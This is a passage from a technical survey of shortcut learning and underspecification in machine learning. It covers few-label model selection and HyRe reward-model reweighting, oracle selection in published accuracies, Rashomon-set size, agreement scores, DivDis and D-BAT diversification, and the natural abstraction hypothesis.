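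Tests on ordinary models also suggest caution about using disagreement to choose which inputs to label. Kay and colleagues compared ways of making this choice on 26 tasks, each with a pool of 9 to 240 trained models. Labelling the input with the most uncertain average prediction, a common measure of disagreement, did worse than random labelling on 14 of them. Camelyon17 was one of these. Over the first 100 labels, the model selected using disagreement was on average 3.1 points less accurate than the best in the pool, compared with 1.8 points using random labels. An average prediction can be uncertain because the models contradict one another or because each model is unsure. In the second case, labelling the input does little to show which model is better.

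Kay and colleagues' own method, CODA, estimates how often each model confuses each class with each other class, then requests the label that should reveal most about which model is best. More than half of the time, it found a model within one point of the best using fewer than 25 labels, and it beat the other methods on 18 of the 26 tasks. On Camelyon17 it too did worse than random labelling, with an average shortfall of 2.9 points. CODA begins by provisionally treating the models' consensus as correct, which would be risky for a set where most models share a shortcut.

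### Weighting the heads instead of picking one

A user with only a few labels may do better to keep all the heads and give some more weight than others. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) does this for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Many people with different preferences mark these pairs, so the pooled data don't determine what any particular user prefers.

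HyRe attaches 100 heads to one pretrained network. Each head adds the output of a small trainable network to that of another small network with fixed random weights. The trainable part learns to compensate for the random part on the training data, but it isn't trained to do so on other data, so the heads give different answers there. HyRe therefore needs no unlabelled target data and no disagreement penalty. In early experiments, such penalties often produced heads that were diverse but inaccurate. The 100 heads add about 550,000 weights to the network's two billion.

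For a new user, HyRe counts the labelled pairs that each head ranks wrongly. If L_k is the count for head k, its weight is

w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_j exp(−L_j),

and the prediction is the weighted sum Σ_k w_k f_k(x). Each mistake divides a head's weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7. After five pairs, a head with no mistakes has 20 times the weight of a head with three. The update takes one pass through the network and no retraining.

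For a choice between two answers, HyRe's rule is the same as Bayes' rule, assuming the right head contradicts the user's labels 27% of the time. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) picks a single pretrained classifier from a pool. As Kay and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies a model's probability of being the best by (1 − q)/q for every correct answer, where q is the assumed rate at which the best model contradicts the labels. Setting q to 0.27 gives HyRe's weights. The method needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best model.

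The assumed error rate makes HyRe tolerant of odd labels. When Lee, Williams and colleagues replaced the count of mistakes with cross-entropy, one confident mistake could reduce a head's weight to almost zero. On a dataset about refusing harmful requests, accuracy after ten labels was 62.3% with cross-entropy and 71.3% with the count. When they made the rule so strict that one head got nearly all the weight, almost all the benefit of going from one label to 20 disappeared. Under the normal rule, the weights after 20 labels were still spread over the equivalent of 43 heads.

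The main test was RewardBench, a collection of 27 preference datasets covering chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives overall accuracy for three starting models. The last two columns show the accuracy with the best head or the best weights for each dataset, found using the test labels.

| Starting model | Without HyRe | Equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Best head | Best weights |
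|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% | 93.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

Equal weighting never improved on the starting model, so the gains come from the labels. The gains are modest, and GRM-Gemma2-2B needed five labels per dataset just to recover what it lost when the heads were added. Ten labels for each of the 27 datasets add up to 270, and the method also needs to know which dataset each question belongs to. The starting models had neither the labels nor that information.

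Results on conflicting preferences are closer to the intended use. Lee, Williams and colleagues used HyRe to adapt one set of heads to human judgements of helpfulness and, separately, of harmlessness. Reweighting the heads for harmlessness raised harmlessness accuracy from 50.9%, with equal weights, to 57.7%. Fine-tuning the whole model on harmlessness data reached 73.3%, but its helpfulness accuracy fell to 32.1%, compared with 64.2% for HyRe. The 100 heads evidently covered only part of the range between the two preferences, and reweighting cannot produce a preference outside the range the heads cover.

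HyRe was also limited on ordinary distribution shifts. On Camelyon17, it raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%, well below the 90.4% that DivDis reached using unlabelled target data. On four other datasets from the WILDS benchmark, it did no better than weighting the models equally. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that random heads capture disagreements over preferences better than they capture structural changes in the data.

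The choice of pairs for the user to label made little difference. After 40 labels, accuracy on RewardBench was 88.8% when choosing pairs at random, and 89.0% and 89.8% with two active strategies. With a single label, choosing at random did slightly better.

### How much published accuracy depends on an oracle

Many of the accuracies in this literature come from oracle selection, which uses the true test labels.

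| Experiments | Basis for choosing the reported model |
|---|---|
| DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC | 16 target labels |
| D-BAT, all datasets except Camelyon17 | Labelled validation images from the test distribution |
| DivDis on the collages | Test labels |
| Input-gradient methods on collages and Camelyon17 | Test labels |
| Benoit and colleagues' comparisons | Test labels |
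| ACE, DivDis and D-BAT in the ACE paper | Test labels, to match heads to features |

Benoit and colleagues regard diversification as the critical stage because no selection procedure can recover a rule that is missing from the set. But a user without the test labels will usually pick a worse model than an oracle that has them.

How much worse depends on the number of candidates. With two heads, as in Daniels and colleagues' experiments, the oracle is only used to match heads to features. This takes one yes-or-no answer, which a few labels can replace if the heads differ greatly. Picking one model from the largest set in the collage experiments, which has 1,024 models, takes at least ten such answers, and many more labels if the models have similar accuracies.

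In HyRe's results for GRM-Gemma2-2B, weights chosen using ten labels per dataset scored 2.6 points higher than equal weights, while the best weights in hindsight scored 6.0 points higher. Reporting only the hindsight figure would have made the method look more than twice as effective.

Larger and more variable sets also score better under oracle selection, even if the variation is pure luck. Lee, Williams and colleagues list an average of 70.3% for ordinary training on Camelyon17, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs. If the runs follow a normal distribution, the best of ten would average about 80%. Teney and colleagues' full procedure averaged less, 77.6% across ten frozen networks, but it takes much less compute because it retrains only the last layer. Their control is fairer to the method, because the results of ordinary last-layer retraining vary so little between seeds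 that oracle selection would not have improved them.

A comparison of two methods is informative only if both have the same number of candidates and choose among them in the same way. The DivDis paper meets this condition on Waterbirds-CC, where Lee and colleagues also selected the better of two ordinary networks.

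## How many equally good solutions are there?

Lee and colleagues usually trained two heads, while the largest set in the collage experiments had 1,024 models. The experimenters chose those numbers. How many solutions were there to find depends on what counts as one solution, which could be any of these:

- a parameter setting, meaning one particular set of weights
- a pattern of predictions, meaning one way of labelling a given collection of inputs
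- a feature, meaning something in the input that a model responds to, such as the bird or the background

Infinitely many parameter settings are equally good. In a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, renumbering the units within a layer, and moving their weights with them, leaves the output unchanged. This alone gives more than 10^1013 settings for a typical function. If the units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, as they commonly do, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged. Counting settings is therefore almost useless for comparing what models do.

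Counting features and counting patterns of labels on the target data both give finite numbers of solutions, but very different ones. Suppose a dataset has k two-valued features, each of which predicts every source label, and the target data contain all 2^k combinations of them. Counting features gives k solutions. A rule that fits the source data must output 0 when every feature is 0 and 1 when every feature is 1, but it can output either label on the other 2^k − 2 combinations, so counting patterns gives 2^(2^k − 2) solutions.

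| Features that predict the source labels | Fitting rules | Fitting rules that use one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as in Waterbirds-CC | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 3 |
| 4, as in the collages | 16,384 | 4 |

With two features, the rules that combine them are "waterbird if either the bird or the background indicates it" and "waterbird only if both do". With four features, only a tiny minority of the rules use a single feature.

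Models can also make the same predictions using different features. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), Gross, Betten and Spieker trained networks to imitate one expert's decisions in tasks with many steps. They used formal verification, which covers every situation a network can reach, to find networks that behaved identically. Some of these networks differed in which inputs affected their output most, but they would count as one solution if we counted patterns of predictions. However, Gross and colleagues ranked the inputs by gradients, which can differ in directions in which the data never vary, so a different ranking doesn't prove a different strategy.

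### One experiment with all three measures

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) used the same networks to measure how many good models there were, how much they disagreed and which features they relied on. They used three tabular datasets and two image collections, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). For each dataset, they trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training examples, or only in which units dropout switched off. In a fourth kind of pool, all three varied.

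They kept the networks whose test accuracy was within a tolerance ε of the best in the pool, with ε between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. This is a looser condition than a fixed limit on error, because if the best network is wrong on 14% of inputs, the others may be too. They then measured three things:

- how many of the 100 networks qualified
- ambiguity, the share of test inputs on which at least two qualifying networks gave different answers
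- for pairs that gave the same answer, how far their lists of the most important inputs overlapped

On the tabular data, changing the order of the examples usually gave the largest sets, and changing the starting weights gave the smallest. Yet the networks with different starting weights disagreed most and shared the fewest important inputs. Their greater disagreement is surprising because adding a network to a set can never lower its ambiguity, so that measure favors larger sets.

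The number of qualifying networks depends mostly on how consistently training reaches a good score. On ISOLET, a collection of spoken letters, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.8 points across starting weights but only 0.9 to 1.2 points across orderings. A wider spread leaves fewer networks close to the best one. One unusually lucky network can also shrink the count by raising the best score.

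On the image datasets, the networks had very similar accuracies, and nearly the whole Fashion-MNIST pool qualified even at small tolerances. Ambiguity was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST but reached about 50% on CIFAR-10. Two networks that are each wrong on 14% of images can disagree on at most 28%, so the CIFAR-10 figure reflects errors that differ across many networks. Ambiguity on CIFAR-10 levelled off at moderate tolerances, which suggests that a fairly small part of the set contained most of the disagreement.

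Apicella and colleagues used test data with no distribution shift. Their results come only from models that training happened to produce, and the theoretical counts of equally good solutions are far larger.

### Every possible labelling

A set of functions is completely flexible if it contains every way of labelling the inputs. Fitting the source data then determines only the labels of the source inputs. Benoit and colleagues point out that with q classes and n new target inputs, this leaves q^n ways to label the target inputs, all consistent with the source data. For ten photographs from Office-Home, which has 65 classes, that is about 10^18. For the 600,030 unlabelled patches of Camelyon17, with two classes, the number has more than 180,000 digits.

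A search through such a set would be hopeless if it favored no pattern over another. If someone labels 100 two-class inputs by tossing a coin, the chance of getting at least 90 right is about 1.5 × 10^−17, so finding one pattern that good would take about 65 quadrillion attempts on average.

Benoit and colleagues prove that requiring models to disagree does not guarantee an efficient search, even though models that differ might be expected to cover the possibilities more evenly. They call two hypotheses diverse if they agree on at most half of the target inputs. Their Proposition 2 states that there are 2n − 1 mutually diverse hypotheses that all have an accuracy of 50% or less on n inputs.

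With four target inputs whose true labels are all 1, these are seven such hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| G | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Any two rows agree on at most two inputs. B and D, for example, agree on inputs 1 and 4. All seven hypotheses can fit the source data perfectly because the source data doesn't include these four inputs.

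The general proof uses the Hadamard code, a list of 2n strings of n zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least half of their places. Swapping zeros and ones at the same places in every string doesn't change how many places any two strings differ in, so we can always choose swaps that turn one string into the true labels. The other 2n − 1 strings then differ from the truth, and from one another, in at least half of their places. With 1,024 target images, this gives 2,047 hypotheses that are no better than guessing.

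Benoit and colleagues state the result for every n, but a Hadamard code of length n doesn't always exist. For three inputs, there should be five hypotheses according to the proposition, but at most three can meet the conditions. The code does exist whenever n is a power of two, so the argument still covers arbitrarily large target sets. Benoit and colleagues also prove a similar result for more than two classes when the number of classes q is prime and n is a power of q. In that case, qn − 1 hypotheses can agree pairwise on at most 1/q of the inputs and still do no better than chance.

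The number 2n − 1 is also the largest number of mutually diverse hypotheses that can all be at or below chance. The Plotkin bound, a standard result in coding theory, allows at most 2n strings that all differ this much. If 2n such hypotheses were all at or below chance, the true labels would differ from each of them by at least as much, making 2n + 1 strings and exceeding the bound. At least one of 2n hypotheses must therefore beat guessing, but a user with 1,024 target images would have to train 2,048 models to guarantee only that.

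The table includes exact opposites, such as B and C, which DivDis penalises, but removing them doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true labels are 1100 and the two heads answer 1010 and 1001. Their answers are independent and each head uses both labels equally often, so DivDis's target penalties are both zero. Yet each head is right on only two of the four inputs. D-BAT can fail in the same way with 1010 and 0101, which disagree on every input and are each right on two.

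Proposition 2 shows that such sets exist, but not that training is likely to find them. Disagreement alone can't identify the intended rule, so diversification has to rely on the network's inductive bias, as DivDis did on the square.

### Why more than two models rarely help

In practice, two models are often enough. Benoit and colleagues tested whether more would help when the network was a poor choice. For each method and dataset, they trained up to five models with the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each set, chosen by oracle selection (worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC).

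| Dataset and method | Two models | Three | Four | Five | Two models, best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

Changing the network helped far more than adding models. D-BAT keeps its earlier models, so its figures can't fall as the set grows, but its third, fourth and fifth models on Waterbirds-CC reached only about 45% each. DivDis trains all its heads together, so an extra head can make the others worse. Its figures on Waterbirds-CC declined as the number of heads rose towards 64, even with the standard pretrained ResNet-50.

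One explanation is that the benchmarks contain too few features for a larger set of models to find. In Waterbirds-CC, only four rules based on the bird and the background fit the source data. A third head has to combine the bird and the background or use something else, such as the brightness of the picture. Using something else would be a success for diversification, but a score based only on recognising birds wouldn't show it.

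The collages support this explanation, since four DivDis heads beat two on all four of the collages' features. Teney and colleagues argue that real image datasets also contain many more than two predictive features, and their accuracy on Camelyon17 kept improving up to about 10 to 14 classifiers. Office-Home fits the explanation less well. It wasn't built around two competing features, yet the best single model hardly improved there either. When Pagliardini and colleagues averaged the models' predictions on Office-Home, D-BAT's lead did grow with up to five models, but adding models can improve an average without producing a better single model.

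Another explanation is that training fails to make the heads differ when there are many of them. Benoit and colleagues report that, in a preliminary investigation, DivDis seemed to minimise its disagreement loss poorly with more than about eight heads. They suspect the cause is averaging the loss over all pairs. Sixty-four heads form 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads barely affect the average. The objective, as they write it, sums the classification losses but averages the disagreement losses, so the disagreement term has 1/32 as much influence on each head with 64 heads as with two. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead of averaging, but report no results for that version.

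It is also possible that the network can't represent the other features well enough for any head to use them. The photographs in the collages, which no DivDis head learned well, may be an example.

Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- Vary the number of predictive features in an artificial dataset and see whether the benefit of extra heads stops at that number. If it does, the benchmark is the limit.
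- Train one head on each known feature using labels, then compute the disagreement objective for those heads. If it is lower than the value that DivDis reaches by itself, the search has failed. If it isn't, the objective gives no reason to prefer those heads.
- Train a classifier with target labels on the network's internal features. If even this classifier can't recognise the birds, adding heads on top of the same features won't help.
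- Scramble one feature at a time in the test images to see what each extra head uses, so that a new but irrelevant feature doesn't look like a failure.

The tests so far show that adding models does little to make up for a badly chosen network, but they don't show that real datasets have only two solutions.

### Measuring the set by volume

When models have continuous weights, one can measure the space they occupy instead of counting them. Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as the ratio

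vol(H′) / vol(H),

where H is the class of models under consideration and H′ is the largest subset whose members all have low training error and low validation error, and all give different predictions on shifted data. "Different" here means that any two members disagree with probability close to 1.

Taken literally, this definition doesn't work for two-class problems, which are the ones the paper considers. If f and h both contradict g on nearly every input, they must agree with each other on nearly every input. H′ can then have at most two members. Two points in a continuous space have no volume, so the ratio is zero however underspecified the task is.

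The paper's method uses a weaker condition, orthogonal input gradients, which many models can satisfy at once. Teney and colleagues propose using the number of models that can be trained under this condition as a practical indicator. In their experiments, the classification loss stayed high for some models and fell normally for others, so one could count the models that converge. They leave a proper test of this idea to future work.

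*A 6 or a 9?* (Zuin and Veloso, 2025) describes the Rashomon ratio as the size of the near-optimal set divided by the size of the whole model class. Size means a count if the class is finite and a volume if it is continuous. The ratio does not require the models to differ. One can estimate it by drawing models at random and recording the share that are good enough.

A straight boundary through the centre of the square can point in any direction through 360 degrees. The boundaries that fit the source data span 90 degrees, so about one in four drawn at random would fit.

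Unlike a count, the volume of fitting models depends on how the models are described. If the fitting boundaries have slopes from 0 to 10, about half of them are steeper than the diagonal when measured by angle, but nine tenths are when measured by slope. Measuring volume uniformly over a neural network's weights is a similarly arbitrary choice, and it may have little to do with which functions training tends to produce.

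A small ratio also doesn't mean that there are few solutions. If a model class can produce every pattern of q possible labels, the ratio of patterns that fit N source labels exactly to all patterns is q^−N, but q^n patterns on the n target inputs remain. With two possible labels, 100 source examples and 100 target inputs, the ratio is about 10^−30 and the number of solutions is about 10^30. Adding target inputs increases the number of solutions but doesn't change the ratio.

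Random sampling would almost never find a good model in such a class. Zuin and Veloso instead sample from a restricted set of models, each built from a random subset of the available features. Their ensembles worked best where the ratio was large, so the ratio is useful for comparing datasets under one sampling procedure. It doesn't measure the proportion of good models among all the functions a network could compute.

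### Growth with the number of records

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated the size of a near-optimal set directly. They treat a model as a list of yes-or-no answers for N records, so there are 2^N possible models. The best model predicts the more likely answer for each record. If record i has probability p_i of a "yes", reversing that prediction lowers expected accuracy by

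w_i / N, where w_i = |2p_i − 1|.

Reversing a prediction adds almost 1/N to the loss if the prediction was nearly certain, and nothing if both labels were equally likely. The near-optimal set contains every combination of reversals that adds at most ε in total.

Suppose four loan applicants have repayment probabilities of 0.95, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. The weights w_i are then 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. If ε is 0.1, the weights of the reversed predictions may add up to at most 0.4. We can therefore leave every prediction unchanged, reverse only the second, third or fourth, or reverse both the third and fourth. The set contains these five of the 16 possible models. If ε is 0.05, it contains three.

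Dai and colleagues prove that for large N the number of models in the set grows roughly as B(ε)^N, where the base B rises from 1 at zero tolerance to at most 2. This holds if the probabilities vary continuously and the tolerance ε is small. On German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, they estimated the probabilities with a statistical model. Raising ε from 0.5 to 2 percentage points raised B from 1.16 to 1.32, and the number of models from 5 × 10^65 to 6 × 10^119. Even the larger set contains less than 10^−181 of all possible models.

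Much of this size comes from records with uncertain labels. If every label were certain, reversing a prediction would lower accuracy by the full 1/N, and a two-point tolerance would allow at most 20 errors among the 1,000 records. That leaves about 3 × 10^41 models, fewer by a factor of more than 10^78.

This multiplicity comes from accepting a slightly worse score on the records themselves, so it disappears at zero tolerance unless two labels are exactly equally likely for some records. The q^n patterns on new target inputs, however, remain even when every model fits the source data perfectly. Diversification methods mostly aim for disagreement on new inputs, although their models can also disagree on the source data if they fit it loosely.

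### What a trained set can reveal

Training a set of models gives only a lower bound on the number of near-optimal patterns. If m models all meet the error threshold and give different predictions on the target data, there are at least m such patterns. If the next model fails to converge or repeats an earlier one, there may still be other patterns that this training procedure can't reach. Confirming the lower bound requires checking each model's error on held-out source data, because a disagreement penalty can raise that error above the threshold.

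Larger samples don't remove this limitation. Apicella and colleagues resampled their pools to see how precisely they had estimated the share of networks that qualified. The median standard deviation of the estimate fell from 9.7 percentage points with 10 networks to 3.2 with 100. A pool of 100 networks is therefore a reasonable sample of what their training procedure produces, but it gives no information about solutions that the procedure never produces. The researchers acknowledge that their pools don't approximate the full near-optimal set.

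The models that training reaches can also differ from most of the set. Dai and colleagues prove that nearly all members of their very large sets use almost the whole error tolerance, because there are far more ways to make many reversals that each add little error than to make a few. When they trained ordinary linear models with varying settings, the ones that qualified were concentrated much closer to the best model, using on average only about 40% of the tolerance on German Credit and about 15% and 2% on two larger datasets.

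Ambiguity measured in a trained pool is a lower bound for the same reason. German Credit has 1,000 records, so with a tolerance of two points, the near-optimal set includes every model that differs from the best one on a single record. For each applicant, some model in the set therefore reverses the prediction, and ambiguity over the full set is 100%. Ambiguity is lower in a trained pool because training rarely produces a model that reverses one arbitrary prediction and leaves the rest unchanged.

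The number of trained models isn't even a lower bound on the number of features. The orthogonality penalty alone produced many collage models that used different pixels of the same digit, which a person would count as one feature. Fifty models with different predictions may also be different mixtures of the same two features. To count features, a researcher has to test what each model responds to and decide how similar two responses must be to count as the same.

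## Why do the solutions found often match human concepts?

Almost all the labellings that fit the source data of Waterbirds-CC would look like noise to a person. A rule could match every source label and still label waterbirds over land arbitrarily, calling the first a waterbird and the next two landbirds. Yet one of DivDis's heads learned to recognise birds fairly well, and Teney and colleagues' models usually relied on one tile of the collage once the manifold penalty was added, even though the training objectives don't describe birds or tiles.

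Inductive bias is part of the reason. Networks learn regularities much more easily than arbitrary lists of answers, so training rarely produces noise-like labellings.

The source labels exclude most of the remaining candidates. Photographs contain many regularities, such as the dominant colour, the brightness of one corner or the direction of the edges. A regularity unrelated to the type of bird agrees with each source label only about half of the time, so only about one in a billion would fit 30 labels. The regularities that fit thousands of labels are the ones correlated with the label in the source data, and in a benchmark the designer put most of these there. The match with human concepts is therefore less surprising than one would expect from the number of labellings that fit.

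### The agreement score

Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, measured how well a labelling suits a type of network. They label a set of training images according to some rule, train two networks on them from different seeds, and compare the networks' answers on new images. The agreement score is

AS = average over new images x of [f₁(x) = f₂(x)],

where the bracket is 1 if the two networks give the same label and 0 otherwise. The score is also averaged over pairs of networks.

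The experiment used CIFAR-10, with 45,000 training images and 5,000 new ones. The labellings based on human concepts divided the ten classes into two groups of five, and ResNet-18 networks had an agreement score of about 0.85 on them. Other labellings gave every image a random label. Networks fitted these labels perfectly on the training images but agreed on only about half of the new images, as expected by chance. Because the random labellings were a fair sample of all possible ones, labellings with a high score must be rare.

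Calculating the score requires no labels for the new images, so a high score doesn't show that the networks are right. Two networks that classify birds by the background agree with each other and make the same mistakes. A low score is more informative, because two networks can't both be right where they disagree.

The agreement score also helps predict which rule a network will learn when two rules fit equally well. Atanov and colleagues took pairs of labellings, trained networks only on images where the two matched, and tested them on images where they differed. The networks tended to follow the labelling with the higher score. When the scores were close, the networks followed neither consistently. This resembles simplicity bias, but the agreement score doesn't require a definition of simplicity in advance.

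### Learnable rules that people would not recognise

If human concepts were the only ones networks learned easily, every labelling with a high agreement score would correspond to a human concept. Atanov and colleagues tested this by searching for high-scoring labellings without using human labels. One network generates a labelling, two others are trained on it for 50 steps, and the procedure adjusts the first network to make the other two agree more. A second term in the objective keeps the labellings different.

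The search found 32 labellings of CIFAR-10 that scored about as well as the human ones. Two of these labellings agreed on 51% of images on average, even after swapping the labels in one when that improved the match, so they were nearly as different as possible. Some seemed to depend on colour, for example separating images with blue sky or water from orange ones. The search found nothing close to most of the human labellings.

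A simpler example is the "green pixel" rule, which labels an image 1 if one particular pixel is greener than a threshold. Atanov and colleagues chose the threshold to divide the images evenly. This rule scored about 0.98, higher than the human groupings, and a network trained on it reached 96% accuracy on new images. Replacing all the other pixels with noise barely changed the accuracy, while randomising that one pixel reduced it to chance. A person looking at examples of the two classes would probably see no pattern.

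Networks can learn even the labels produced by an untrained network with random weights, with a score of about 0.85. Atanov and colleagues used such labels as shortcuts. They trained a network to recognise blond hair using only the CelebA portraits on which an untrained network's labels matched the hair colour, then tested it on the others. Accuracy was 42%, compared with 94% when they divided the portraits at random. A network may well learn a rule with no human meaning even when a human concept also fits the data.

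Pretraining can bring the labellings closer to human concepts. Atanov and colleagues repeated the search using features from SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph, including copies with changed colours. The labellings they found were noticeably closer to the human groupings, and one seemed to pick out vehicles against various backgrounds. But people chose the alterations knowing that a red car and a blue car are both cars, so some of the improvement came from human knowledge built into the pretraining.

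### What models learn when they have to disagree

A disagreement penalty could push a model towards noise, since giving arbitrary answers on the target data is an easy way to differ. Benoit and colleagues used the agreement score to check whether this happens. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the correct rule was a grouping of the ten classes, and the shortcut was one of the labellings from "Task Discovery". The two matched on every source image and were unrelated in the unlabelled images. They trained models on these data with D-BAT and DivDis, used the models' answers to label the images, then trained new networks on those labels and measured how well the networks agreed with each other. They did the same on Waterbirds.

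| Labelling | CIFAR-10, agreement score | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Waterbirds, agreement score | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random labels outside the source data | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

Other networks could learn the models' answers about as easily as the correct labels, so the penalty had not produced noise. But the models' accuracy was not far above chance on CIFAR-10 and well below chance on Waterbirds, so they had learned some regularity other than the intended one. Benoit and colleagues found the same combination of high agreement and low accuracy on CIFAR-10 with two other architectures.

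However, high agreement is weak evidence here, because each labelling came from the same type of network as those used to score it. An untrained network's labelling also scores about 0.85, so labellings from this type of network may score well regardless of what the method has learned.

None of these models was pretrained. When Benoit and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT and from 28.9% to 81.3% for DivDis. The agreement scores hardly changed, so the models learned regular rules with or without pretraining, but pretraining made it much more likely that one of the rules would be about birds.

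### Architecture and pretraining

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten starting networks, varying the architecture and the pretraining. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC for five of them, with two models per set. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The last row for each architecture shows the result of pretraining with ImageNet's category labels, and the middle rows show the results of pretraining on its photographs alone.

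| Starting network | Ordinary training | D-BAT, second model | DivDis, better head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 (no labels) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ViT-B/16, masked autoencoder (no labels) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.1% | 22.7% |

The best starting network beat the second-best by about 11 points for D-BAT and 21 for DivDis. Accuracy under ordinary training did not predict these differences. MoCo-v2 did best under ordinary training, but D-BAT barely improved its accuracy. The masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, started at 11.9% and gained more than 40 points from D-BAT.

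For ResNet-50, pretraining with labels worked much better than any of the three methods without labels. ImageNet's categories include dozens of kinds of bird, so a network pretrained on its labels has already learned human categories of bird, and it would be less surprising if one of its heads then found "bird". But the two transformers don't fit this explanation. Pretraining with labels made almost no difference to D-BAT's result and lowered DivDis's. The results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 17 points over three seeds.

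On Office-Home, the best choice was the transformer pretrained with labels, which beat the second-best by 17 points for D-BAT and 15 for DivDis. Most of that gap has little to do with diversification, since ordinary training already reached 75.9% with the best network and 61.2% with the masked autoencoder. A network's accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict how well it would work with these methods. The masked autoencoder had the highest ImageNet accuracy but was never the best choice. Another transformer, pretrained with DINO, ranked third on ImageNet, but DivDis reached only about 10% with it on both datasets.

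The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. In Benoit and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, changing only the unlabelled photographs changed whether a fully connected network or ResNet-18 performed better with D-BAT. They used the agreement score to find a shortcut from "Task Discovery" that suited each network, and both shortcuts had higher agreement scores than the correct rule. They then trained each network on the source data and replaced its shortcut's labels on all other images with the network's own predictions, which made the shortcut suit that network even better.

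When Benoit and colleagues moved gradually from one set of photographs to the other, accuracy changed roughly linearly. They also repeated the experiment, replacing the fully connected network with a vision transformer. The transformer was more accurate than the model it was compared with on photographs that suited it (76.4% against 58.1%) and less accurate on the others (68.1% against 79.0%).

They compare this construction to an adversarial attack, because they chose the data to make one network fail. The construction shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they occur in data that nobody designed. It also shows that two ordinary architectures can prefer different shortcuts in the same photographs, which matters for any claim that learners converge on the same concepts.

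### The natural abstractions hypothesis

Inductive bias explains why the solutions are regular, but not why people would have words for them. One proposed reason is that the world itself favours certain concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out this idea in *Alignment By Default* (2020) and later named it the natural abstraction hypothesis. It has three parts:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly all the information that matters far away from the system.
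- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Many different kinds of learner come to use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth uses a tree as an example. Someone some distance away can't use the exact positions of its molecules, because random motion in the air between wipes out that information. The concept "tree" discards such details and keeps what helps predict other things, including other trees. A system that must make predictions with limited capacity should therefore end up using this concept or a similar one. As evidence, Wentworth points out that many networks trained without labels represent trees simply, for example by the activity of a single unit.

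The argument applies to learners that have to predict many things. A classifier only has to predict one label, so the green-pixel rule doesn't contradict the hypothesis. The rule is useful for predicting that label, but one pixel's exact shade is little help in predicting the rest of the picture.

The collage experiments offer some support for the hypothesis, because the models used recognisable regions instead of scattered pixels once the manifold penalty was added. That penalty relies on a learned summary of whole images, which is where recognisable features should come from if the hypothesis is right.

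Readers of Wentworth's later post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* disputed the claim that learners converge. One pointed out that languages, cultures and academic fields use different concepts, even though human brains are nearly identical. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who cross the same ocean as Western sailors but track their progress differently, by imagining how a third island moves against the stars. Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, even though it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators found Western maps very hard to understand.

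Wentworth accepts that not every mind uses every natural concept, since people on a tropical island may never need "snow". But Wentworth claims that the possible concepts are approximately discrete, so no two people have notions of snow that are different but arbitrarily close. Wentworth argues that this is why people can learn a word's meaning from a few examples. If the possible meanings formed a continuous range, a few examples would fit infinitely many of them.

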